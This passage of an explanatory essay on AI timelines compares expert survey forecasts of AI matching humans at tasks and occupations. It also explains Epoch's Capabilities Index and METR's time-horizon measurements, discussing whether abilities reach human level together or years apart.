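Both versions included instructions to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is an inherent advantage, such as jury service. The task question refers to every task, not to the work of most professions, which resolves the ambiguity in RAND's account of it.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecast reached 50 per cent in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. These are usually called median dates, but they come from the averaged curve, not the middle respondent. The forecast reached 10 per cent in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations, so for a planner worried about early arrival the gap is ten years rather than 69.

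AI Impacts has since repeated the survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The group emailed 19,874 addresses in December 2024, analysed 1,580 responses and published the results in September 2026. The answers came a year before coding agents changed many programmers' minds. The survey team also thinks it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws on.

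| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

### Why occupations get a later date than tasks

A belief that AI will master separate tasks early and whole jobs late cannot explain the difference between the two dates, because the task question already includes the slowest task. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job that consists of those tasks, so the date for occupations should be the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. If jobs required all five skills, for example, someone who believed the five-skill table would answer "14 years" to both questions.

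"Every task" includes deciding what to do next and taking account of how the parts of a job affect each other, so the need for this work doesn't show that a job is more than a list of tasks.

Grace and colleagues, who ran the surveys, have seen the problem from the start. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, calls the two questions "logically similar", although the occupation question produced a date 122 years away. The researchers write that they do not know why the answers differ, and that the difference would seem to be a framing effect if the two questions refer to the same event. They often gave different versions of a question to random groups, so differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

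They do point out two differences in presentation. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before people answered the occupation question, they had to estimate when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to go. The preprint, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), adds that people may have pictured physical work when thinking of occupations but not when thinking of tasks, or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues also confuse feasibility with adoption when they describe the occupation question as requiring economic deployment.

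How the question is asked can shift these dates by many years. Half of the respondents gave a year for a stated probability, and the other half gave a probability for a stated year. For the task question, the 50 per cent point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

One plausible reading is that the task question made people think of AI's general level, while the occupation question led them to picture the hardest job they could name. Another result fits this reading. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they entered it. Projected forwards, those rates would bring the median area to human level in 19 years. When asked directly about every task, respondents gave 24 years, only slightly later, as if almost all areas would reach human level at about the same time. Their answer for every occupation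 was 93 years.

If that reading is right, the same community answers one question in a way that fits a cone and the other in a way that fits a star. The 69-year gap then measures how much an answer depends on what people have in mind, and it shouldn't be used to estimate how unevenly researchers expect AI to progress.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the American public and Anthropic's staff that Anthropic published in October, found a similar contrast. While 39 per cent of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, only 5 per cent of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91 per cent and over half. Perhaps people really expect uneven progress, with AI more capable in science than in ordinary work. But they also know their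 own jobs in detail and a Nobel laureate's hardly at all, so the difference may again come from how concretely they imagine the work. The two explanations are hard to separate because the questions differ in both the kind of work and how well respondents know it.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. It counts a system as AGI only if the system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on answers from April and May 2026, gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

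The same panel also forecast when a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Both the experts and the superforecasters therefore put about two decades between this level of software ability and AGI.

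This is better evidence of a belief in uneven progress than the AI Impacts gap is, because the two questions describe clearly different achievements. But unevenness doesn't explain all of the interval. Completing a day-long programming task four times out of five is well short of outperforming a top software engineer, so even coding would have to improve further after 2030.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, has much earlier dates. Its July 2026 list of AGI questions puts "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Each question consists of a short list of tests, and a system can pass them all without matching the best professionals in the occupation that suits it least. The stronger question may therefore be easier to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, even though it includes a robotics test that the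 definition leaves out.

| Forecast | What AI must do | Date with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026, weaker question | Pass a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, stronger question | Pass a harder list, including robotics | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
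| AI experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

Harder milestones do not always have later dates. The date for doing every task, including physical ones, is earlier than the date for doing all mainly non-physical jobs, though it should take at least as long. Different groups of people gave these dates at different times, so differences in definition explain only part of the spread.

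Forecast dates also change quickly even when the definition stays the same. The Metaculus median that Grace and colleagues cite moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for both weak and strong AGI have shortened from about 50 years to about five, even where the criteria include robotics.

Some researchers think that AGI is already here, if it is defined loosely enough. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in the first days of October 2026, and 22.3 per cent said that AGI exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a much weaker requirement than doing every such task. Yet over half of the same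 respondents thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to support many conclusions about the field as a whole.

### Guessing which skill comes last

Separate dates improve a forecast only if the forecaster has some idea which skills AI will acquire slowly, and the 2023 survey gives a reason to doubt that forecasters do. Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, and respondents expected 33 of them within ten years. The other six were mostly intellectual. Respondents put installing the electrical wiring in a new house 17 years away, but writing a high-quality machine-learning paper 19 years away, proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal 22 and solving a famous open problem in mathematics 27.

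When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be fully automatable, they most often chose computing and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers. AI has since advanced fastest in those fields. Wiblin counts an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry among the main developments of 2026. *hurtling through 2026*, a post from the blog Planned Obsolescence, reviews a set of forecasts made that January. One was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer the forecaster thought this forecast had clearly failed, but on closer inspection decided the case was more ambiguous. Even if the case is ambiguous, it came about two decades before the researchers' date.

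Their mistake resembles the one behind Moravec's paradox. Research mathematics is among the hardest things people do, so AI researchers expected it to be one of the last tasks machines would master. But proofs can be checked, which is a great advantage for a machine. A forecaster who had used the survey to fill in the five-skill table would have given mathematics one of the lowest yearly gains, and might have concluded that the other skills would come first.

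## Epoch's single index of capability

Benchmark scores provide the strongest statistical evidence for the cone picture because they measure how AI performance has actually changed, while surveys record only what people expect. A new model that beats its predecessors on one test usually beats them on most others. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern to summarize each model's capability as a single number, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks.

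The index also makes it possible to compare GPT-4 with the models of 2026. Few individual benchmarks can usefully do this because, according to Epoch AI, they tend to saturate within one to three years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed a way to link tests of different difficulty into one long scale. Three of the five researchers work at Epoch and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work.

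### One ability, many tests

If several models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new test is. Models that took only one of the two can then be placed on the same scale. Exam boards use a similar method, called item response theory, to compare students who took different exams.

Ho and colleagues give each model m an ability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. An S-curve links them to the score:

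score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as ability increases. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 has a predicted score of σ(0.1 × (150 − 140)) = σ(1) ≈ 0.73, or 73 per cent. A model at 130 would score 27 per cent and a model at 170 would score 95 per cent. Going from 170 to 180 would add only about three percentage points, because the benchmark is close to saturation.

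A model with a single index value can therefore score very differently on different benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an index value of 142 scored 78 per cent on a mock mathematics competition and 19 per cent on FrontierMath.

The researchers collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. They did not use each model's release date or how much computation went into it, so the steady rise in ability they found over time was not assumed by the method.

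The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, because adding ten to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. No value on the scale corresponds to human level.

The public index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In November 2026 Epoch changed how it estimates the values, mainly to better estimate their uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which keeps the same three quantities.

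### The record since GPT-4

The best models have gained about 41 points in three and a half years.

| Model | Release | Index value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

These values come from different editions of the index, and scores shift slightly as Epoch adds data. They are also imprecise. The 90 per cent interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to about half a year of progress.

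The best score rose by an average of about 12 points a year over the whole period. Epoch AI estimates that it rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch advises caution about values from before 2023, when far fewer scores were available.

Ho and colleagues had already found a break in the same month, with progress 1.95 times as fast after it as before. Their result alone is doubtful, because when they tested their method on artificial data in which nothing had sped up, it reported a false acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. However, Epoch AI compared several possible curves on four measures of progress and found strong evidence of a faster pace in three, including METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. For those three measures, two separate straight lines predicted held-out data better than one line or a continuously accelerating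 curve.

The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason this way. The dates don't match perfectly, because the estimated break comes five months before that release. The comparison also somewhat overstates the effect of reasoning training, since the leading companies have put most of their effort into reasoning models.

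Progress in 2026 shows no second break in the trend. GPT-6 Astra came about 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 17 points higher, a rate of roughly 16 points a year. Ho and colleagues' trend, converted to the public scale, is 13 to 16 points a year, so a straight line drawn in late 2025 would have predicted the result well.

### How much one factor explains

Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe a model. They chose one for simplicity, so the evidence for the cone picture is how well that number fits benchmark scores. The fitted curve accounts for an average of 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 per cent on those with more than 25.

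Rank correlation, a simpler measure, also shows that benchmarks tend to put models in similar orders. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put models in exactly the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Epoch AI found a median of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. For pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68, not much lower than the 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

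Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how many separate abilities the scores reflect. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then further sums that capture the remaining variation. The first sum accounts for about half of the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all the benchmarks. The rest of the variation is mostly spread across sums that each capture little and look like noise. However, Epoch filled in many missing scores using similar models, which may have made the data look tidier than they are.

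Only the second component comes close to standing out from noise. Models score high on it if they are good at using computers and completing office tasks but weaker at vision and very advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the component is called "Claudiness". Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds the same lead in software in recent versions, but the weakness in mathematics may be fading. In mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general level, a gap equal to less than a month of progress at the current pace.

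Earlier studies found different numbers of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, a post on AI evaluation, one study from 2023 found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found a single general factor. Such conflicts arise partly because the collections of tests are not diverse enough, according to the post.

A strong common factor can also arise simply because models improve over time. Among children aged five to fifteen, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, although height has no effect on vocabulary. Newer AI models likewise benefit from more computation and better training, so they outscore older ones on almost any test. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years show higher correlations for this reason. A stricter test would compare models released within a few months of each other, and the differences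 between companies would then matter more.

Epoch's analysis of Claudiness describes two possible causes of the pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds. Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. It considers the large sums that companies spend on specialised training data stronger evidence.

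An ability that lags behind would tend to catch up by itself in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would catch up only if a company had a reason to work on it and a suitable way to train for it. General progress in the contingent world would also depend on continued investment across many fields.

### Rising together, arriving apart

Abilities that rise in step can still reach human level years apart, as coding and planning did in the invented system. On the index, this happens because "human level" falls at a different place for each benchmark, depending on how well people do on it. If people score h_b on benchmark b, a model matches them when its ability reaches

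H_b = D_b + (1/α_b) ln(h_b / (1 − h_b)).

Two invented tests, A and B, both have a slope of 0.1. Test A has a difficulty of 140 and people score 50 per cent on it, so its human-level mark is 140. Test B is only slightly harder for AI, with a difficulty of 150, but people score 97 per cent on it, so its human-level mark is about 185. If AI starts at 140 and gains 15 points a year, its scores on the two tests change as follows.

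| Year | AI's ability | Score on test A | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 50% | 27% |
| 1 | 155 | 82% | 62% |
| 2 | 170 | 95% | 88% |
| 3 | 185 | 99% | 97% |
| Human score | – | 50% | 97% |

One number predicts both columns exactly, and any model that beats another on test A also beats it on test B, so the rank correlation is 1. Yet AI matches people on test A three years before it does on test B, because the two human-level marks are 45 points apart.

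The index supports the cone picture's claim that one number can describe a system's ability across tasks, but not its claim that abilities reach human level at about the same date. The second claim would need separate evidence that the index scores corresponding to human level in different abilities are close together. If those scores all fell within five points of each other, AI would pass them within four months and the cone would be a good approximation. If they were spread over 90 points, passing them all would take six years.

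Epoch estimates that progress ran at 8 points a year before April 2024. At that rate, covering the 45 points between the two tests would take more than five and a half years. Faster progress shortens that interval and leaves less time to use the capabilities that arrive early as a warning of the later ones.

Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but they can't show whether AI is advancing equally fast in both fields, because Epoch rescales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them to compare long-term trends. The indices can show that a model is better at mathematics than its general level would suggest, but only relative to other models. They don't show whether the model is ahead of or behind people in either field.

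### What the benchmarks leave out

A common factor can only cover abilities that the benchmarks test. Most of the 38 benchmarks in the original paper consist of questions with known answers or computer tasks with a checkable result, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the selection is probably biased towards fields such as mathematics and reasoning. None of the benchmarks requires a physical robot. The public index has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate index for that field.

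The trend depends little on any particular test, which is the researchers' best defence of it. They repeated the analysis 100 times with random sets of benchmarks removed, and the median rate of progress barely changed, from 0.55 to 0.54 of the paper's units a year. They also checked whether companies had inflated the results by training for famous tests. Models did slightly better on benchmarks that the leading companies report than on those they don't, but the difference amounted to less than three months of progress and could easily have been due to chance.

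Both checks use the same pool of digital, checkable tests. Removing some leaves others of the same kind, so the result can't show how AI would do on work that none of them resembles. The choice of tests also affects how much each kind of test counts in the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though nothing about AI had changed.

AI looks less capable on tests from outside the usual pool. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a new test, based on a complex board game, of whether AI improves at a difficult task with repeated attempts. The first results suggest that it struggles to learn from experience. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch also tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which top the index. The index may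 well have ranked the six correctly, since the best model can still fall short of an employee.

The index has risen nearly twice as fast since 2024 as it did before, but abilities that are hard to check could have kept improving at their old pace. Much of the progress in reasoning models came from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which also make up most of the index.

### Straight line or exponential?

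The index has risen along a fairly straight line since 2024, but whether progress looks steady or explosive depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the index. This follows from the S-curve the researchers chose. If they replaced each ability C with X = e^C, and wrote the natural logarithm of X in the formula in place of C, every predicted score would stay the same, but X would grow exponentially instead of in a straight line.

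METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of fifteen points a year would mean three doublings, or an eightfold increase. Successive models might go from 150 to 165 to 180 on the index in two years while their time horizons grew from 2 hours to 16 to 128. The same progress can therefore look steady on the index and explosive when measured by time horizon.

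Hours of work are easier to understand than index points, but they may not be a more natural unit. A 16-hour task isn't necessarily eight times as hard as a two-hour one, and an employer may value it at much more or much less than eight times as much. Ho and colleagues' conversion between the two scales fits the data well, but they still call such interpretations fairly speculative.

The axis does affect forecasts, because forecasters tend to extend whatever looks like a straight line. Someone who drew a straight line through the first two time horizons in the example would expect 30 hours in the second year, not 128. The sensible choice is the scale on which simple trends have best predicted new results, and straight lines on the index have predicted them well so far.

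The dates when AI reaches human level are more robust to the choice of axis. If human level on some ability is 180 on the index, it is 128 hours in the example, and AI reaches both in the same year. Two abilities that reach human level three years apart therefore stay three years apart, even when changing the axis turns a cone with straight sides into one with flared sides.

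## METR's time horizons in different kinds of work

Epoch's index can't show whether different abilities reach human level together. METR's time horizons are better suited to this because they measure every kind of work in the same unit, hours of skilled human work. Researchers can therefore compare how long a task AI can manage in different kinds of work, such as fixing programs and filling in web forms, and how quickly that length grows in each. If the cone picture were right, the horizons would be similar in every kind of work, or at least converging.

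### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, nearly all from software and AI research. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Getting a program to test trading strategies about 30 times faster takes eight hours.

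Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks while being timed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, successes in one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks. METR now uses 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29 per cent of the lengths are values given by experts rather than measured averages.

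Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program scores the results. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits each model's results with σ, the S-curve that Epoch uses for benchmark scores:

p = σ(β (log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, p is the model's chance of success, and β is the steepness of the curve. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h.

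Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a steepness of 0.6.

| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

For the 80% horizon, σ(x) must be 0.8, so x is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the task must be 2.3 halvings shorter than two hours, or about 24 minutes. The same model's 99% horizon would be 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most very short, and a few faulty ones could change the answer.

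Real models show a similar drop between 50% and 80% reliability. METR gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) cite an 80% horizon of 26 minutes for the same model in the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207. Models therefore reach a given horizon at 80% reliability a fairly constant time after they reach it at 50%. If horizons double every four months, a fivefold gap takes about nine months to close.

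The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Seven years of software tasks

The software series now runs from seconds to more than a working day.

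| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added to the series) | At least 16 hours |

These readings come from different editions of the measurement, so small differences between them mean little, but the growth is far too large for that to matter. Kwa and colleagues first estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which added more tasks in January, put the figure at 196 days for 2019 to 2025. Growth sped up within that period. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's estimate of 131 days since 2023 (95 per cent interval 107 to 161 days), and METR's January estimate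 for the period since 2024 was 89 days. In March METR corrected a mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, so 89 days is probably a little too short.

The acceleration also rests on less data than the long trend. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range the best models' time horizons passed through in 2025. Becker doubts that reinforcement learning sped up AI progress in general. He suggests that the tasks METR can measure increasingly resemble the tasks companies train on, because both must be easy to check automatically. The measured gains would then be real but cover a shrinking share of all work.

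METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added the warning on the day it added Claude Mythos Preview, which Nguyen and Fithian describe as the end of the series. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours. To locate a model's 50% point, the researchers need many tasks that the model usually completes and many that it usually fails. The benchmark has hardly any tasks that the best models of 2026 usually fail, so it is close to saturation, even though the scale has no upper limit.

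Nguyen and Fithian also question whether multiplying the horizon by a given factor always represents the same amount of progress. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time the task takes a human. They found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's method did, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They do not dispute the exponential growth.

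### Beyond software

In July 2025 two METR researchers, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, applied METR's time-horizon method to other kinds of work in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*. METR reports that horizons follow similar exponential trends across domains but differ in absolute length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Becker found the growth rates much more similar than he had expected. He singles out operating a computer by looking at the screen as an area where horizons are far behind.

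OSWorld is a benchmark of simple computer tasks, such as changing a setting or editing a file. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay on why AI with an hour-long horizon had not automated ten-minute jobs, reports that people completed about 73 per cent of these tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds. The best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40 per cent. If longer tasks were also harder for AI systems, their 50% horizon for this work was probably under two minutes. The best software horizon was then between one and two hours, which is roughly 30 to 60 times longer, or five to six doublings. The comparison is crude, because the median time for a whole benchmark is not a horizon and people also failed many of the tasks.

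Some other work differs from software in the opposite direction. The same essay points out that AI could already find information in texts that most people would need days to read. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes that models failed at some simple spatial reasoning that people do quickly. The time a person needs is a common unit for all these tasks, but it is a poor guide to which of them AI will find hard.

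Hobbs and colleagues likewise report that AI was improving rapidly, from a relatively low baseline, at operating computers by sight and handling simulated objects. Their paper also extends horizon trends to 2030 for several domains. Xavier (2026) writes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that these domains include scientific reasoning, software, web navigation and robotics, and that the OECD presents the projections as illustrations rather than predictions.

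The OECD's scenarios also allow for uneven outcomes. If rapid progress continues, Hobbs and colleagues expect AI in 2030 to do many digital tasks that take a professional a month, but still struggle to learn continually and handle complex real-world situations. They add variants called "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI", in which a particular ability lags. They assign no probabilities, and their evidence ends in October 2025.

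Evidence from 2026 suggests the rates may differ somewhat too. *Think Fast* (2026) measured how long a task models can complete without first writing out their reasoning. The doubling time ranged from 246 days in the fastest category to 387 in the slowest, but some categories contained few benchmarks and the paper calls the differences noisy. If these figures were exact and the two categories started with equal horizons, one horizon would be about three times as long as the other after three years. The UK AI Security Institute tracks a separate horizon for cyber tasks.

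### How far behind is a shorter horizon?

A shorter horizon can be converted into a delay. If the leading domain has horizon h₁ and another has horizon h₂, the second is log₂(h₁ / h₂) doublings behind. A horizon 64 times shorter is six doublings behind, since 2⁶ = 64. If both horizons double every four months, the second domain reaches any given horizon two years after the first.

When the doubling times differ, the delay depends on the length of task in question. A domain with a current horizon h and a doubling time D reaches a target horizon H after

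D × log₂(H / h).

Suppose the time horizon for software work is 16 hours and doubles every four months, while the horizon for computer use is 15 minutes, which is 64 times shorter. The following table shows how many months each would take to reach three targets.

| Target horizon | Software, doubling every 4 months | Computer use, doubling every 4 months | Computer use, doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
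| 16 hours | 0 | 24 | 36 |
| 128 hours | 12 | 36 | 54 |
| 1,024 hours | 24 | 48 | 72 |

With equal doubling times, computer use is always 24 months behind. With a six-month doubling time, the delay is 36 months at the first target, 42 at the second and 48 at the third. The delay would keep growing as long as both trends continued.

METR's comparison fits the first of these patterns best. On a logarithmic scale, the trends for different domains look like parallel lines at different heights. The difference in height is well supported, because a factor of 30 or more is much larger than the likely errors. The similarity of the slopes is less certain. The non-software estimates come from benchmarks not designed for this purpose, and noise could hide a moderate difference in slope.

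Parallel lines contradict both versions of the cone picture. The strict version requires the lines to be at equal heights, and the weaker one requires the gaps between them to close, which would happen only if time horizons doubled faster in the lagging domains than in the leading ones. A forecaster who expects the gaps to close needs a reason, such as companies shifting their training effort from software to office work.

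The same pattern is fairly good news for readiness, because if the lines stay parallel, progress in the leading domain gives warning of similar progress in the others. An employment ministry that saw AI take over day-long programming tasks could expect it to manage day-long clerical work on a screen about two years later. The gap would be three and a half years if time horizons doubled every seven months, but only about 18 months if they doubled every 89 days, which is METR's figure.

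### Work where length matters little

This arithmetic depends on longer tasks being reliably harder for AI, which is not true in some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian report that when METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time a person needed was only weakly related to whether models succeeded, and METR's researchers doubted that a horizon was a sound measure there.

Task length is also only weakly related to success in ordinary office work. In their worker evaluations, Mertens and colleagues found that a task ten times as long was only about 6.6 percentage points less likely to be done acceptably. In roughly half of the broad occupational groups they compared, they could not distinguish the effect of length from zero.

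A curve this flat makes the horizon almost meaningless. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues report for all their models together, the 80% horizon would be over 100,000 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of weeks could have an 80% horizon of seconds. On METR's software tasks, the 80% horizon is only four to six times shorter.

Doubling times become misleading for the same reason. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task AI can complete at a fixed success rate doubles every 2.7 months, or grows about 22-fold a year, which is faster than most of METR's software estimates. Yet in the same data, success on tasks of a given length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and the failure rate took more than two years to halve. One doubling of the horizon raises the chance of success on a two-hour task from 50 to 65 per cent in the invented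 software model with a steepness of 0.6, but raises success by only about two percentage points in the office data.

Two domains with the same doubling time may therefore seem to be changing at very different speeds to the people who do the work. For office tasks, it is better to forecast the success rate at an acceptable standard.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

Any date calculated from doublings depends on the doublings continuing. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) and arrived at mid-2029, or about 2027 if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued. Some AGI forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, use such extrapolations in their forecasts.

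Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, object that the same data fit a curve that levels off. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had argued that any such point must be far in the future.

The S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, about 27 compared with 340. But this comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted it directly to the horizons, so the few models with the longest horizons largely determined its shape. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally whether a model's horizon is two seconds or two hours. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested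 both curves only on the data they had used to fit them.

They also offer an explanation for a slowdown. In their second model, AI ability is the product of two technologies, the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason, and each follows its own S-curve. They estimate that the base model's growth began to slow in November 2024, just as reasoning was taking off, so total growth looked exponential. Reasoning would reach its inflection point in June 2026, and progress would then level off unless another breakthrough of similar size arrived.

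Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and describe their analysis as "a compelling alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal". They do not claim that AI has stopped improving. METR replies on its results page that it has seen no evidence of a slowdown, and that fitting an S-curve to data from only its early, rising part is unreliable because small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

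Later results have counted heavily against the simple S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best horizon in mid-2025 was around two hours, which implies a ceiling of roughly four. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is far above that, even though readings above 16 hours are unreliable. The two-part model is harder to rule out because its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and the METR series stops in May.

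Progress could also slow if computation grows more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms depend on more computation for experiments, so that halving the growth rate of computation would halve the growth rate of the horizon. In its main example, a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delays are longer for higher reliability. Slower growth would also lengthen the interval between domains, since six doublings take twice as long if each doubling does.

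### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that can check the answer. Most jobs have neither, and they involve colleagues, changing circumstances and unwritten goals, so a critic can reasonably say that the horizons overstate what AI can do at work.

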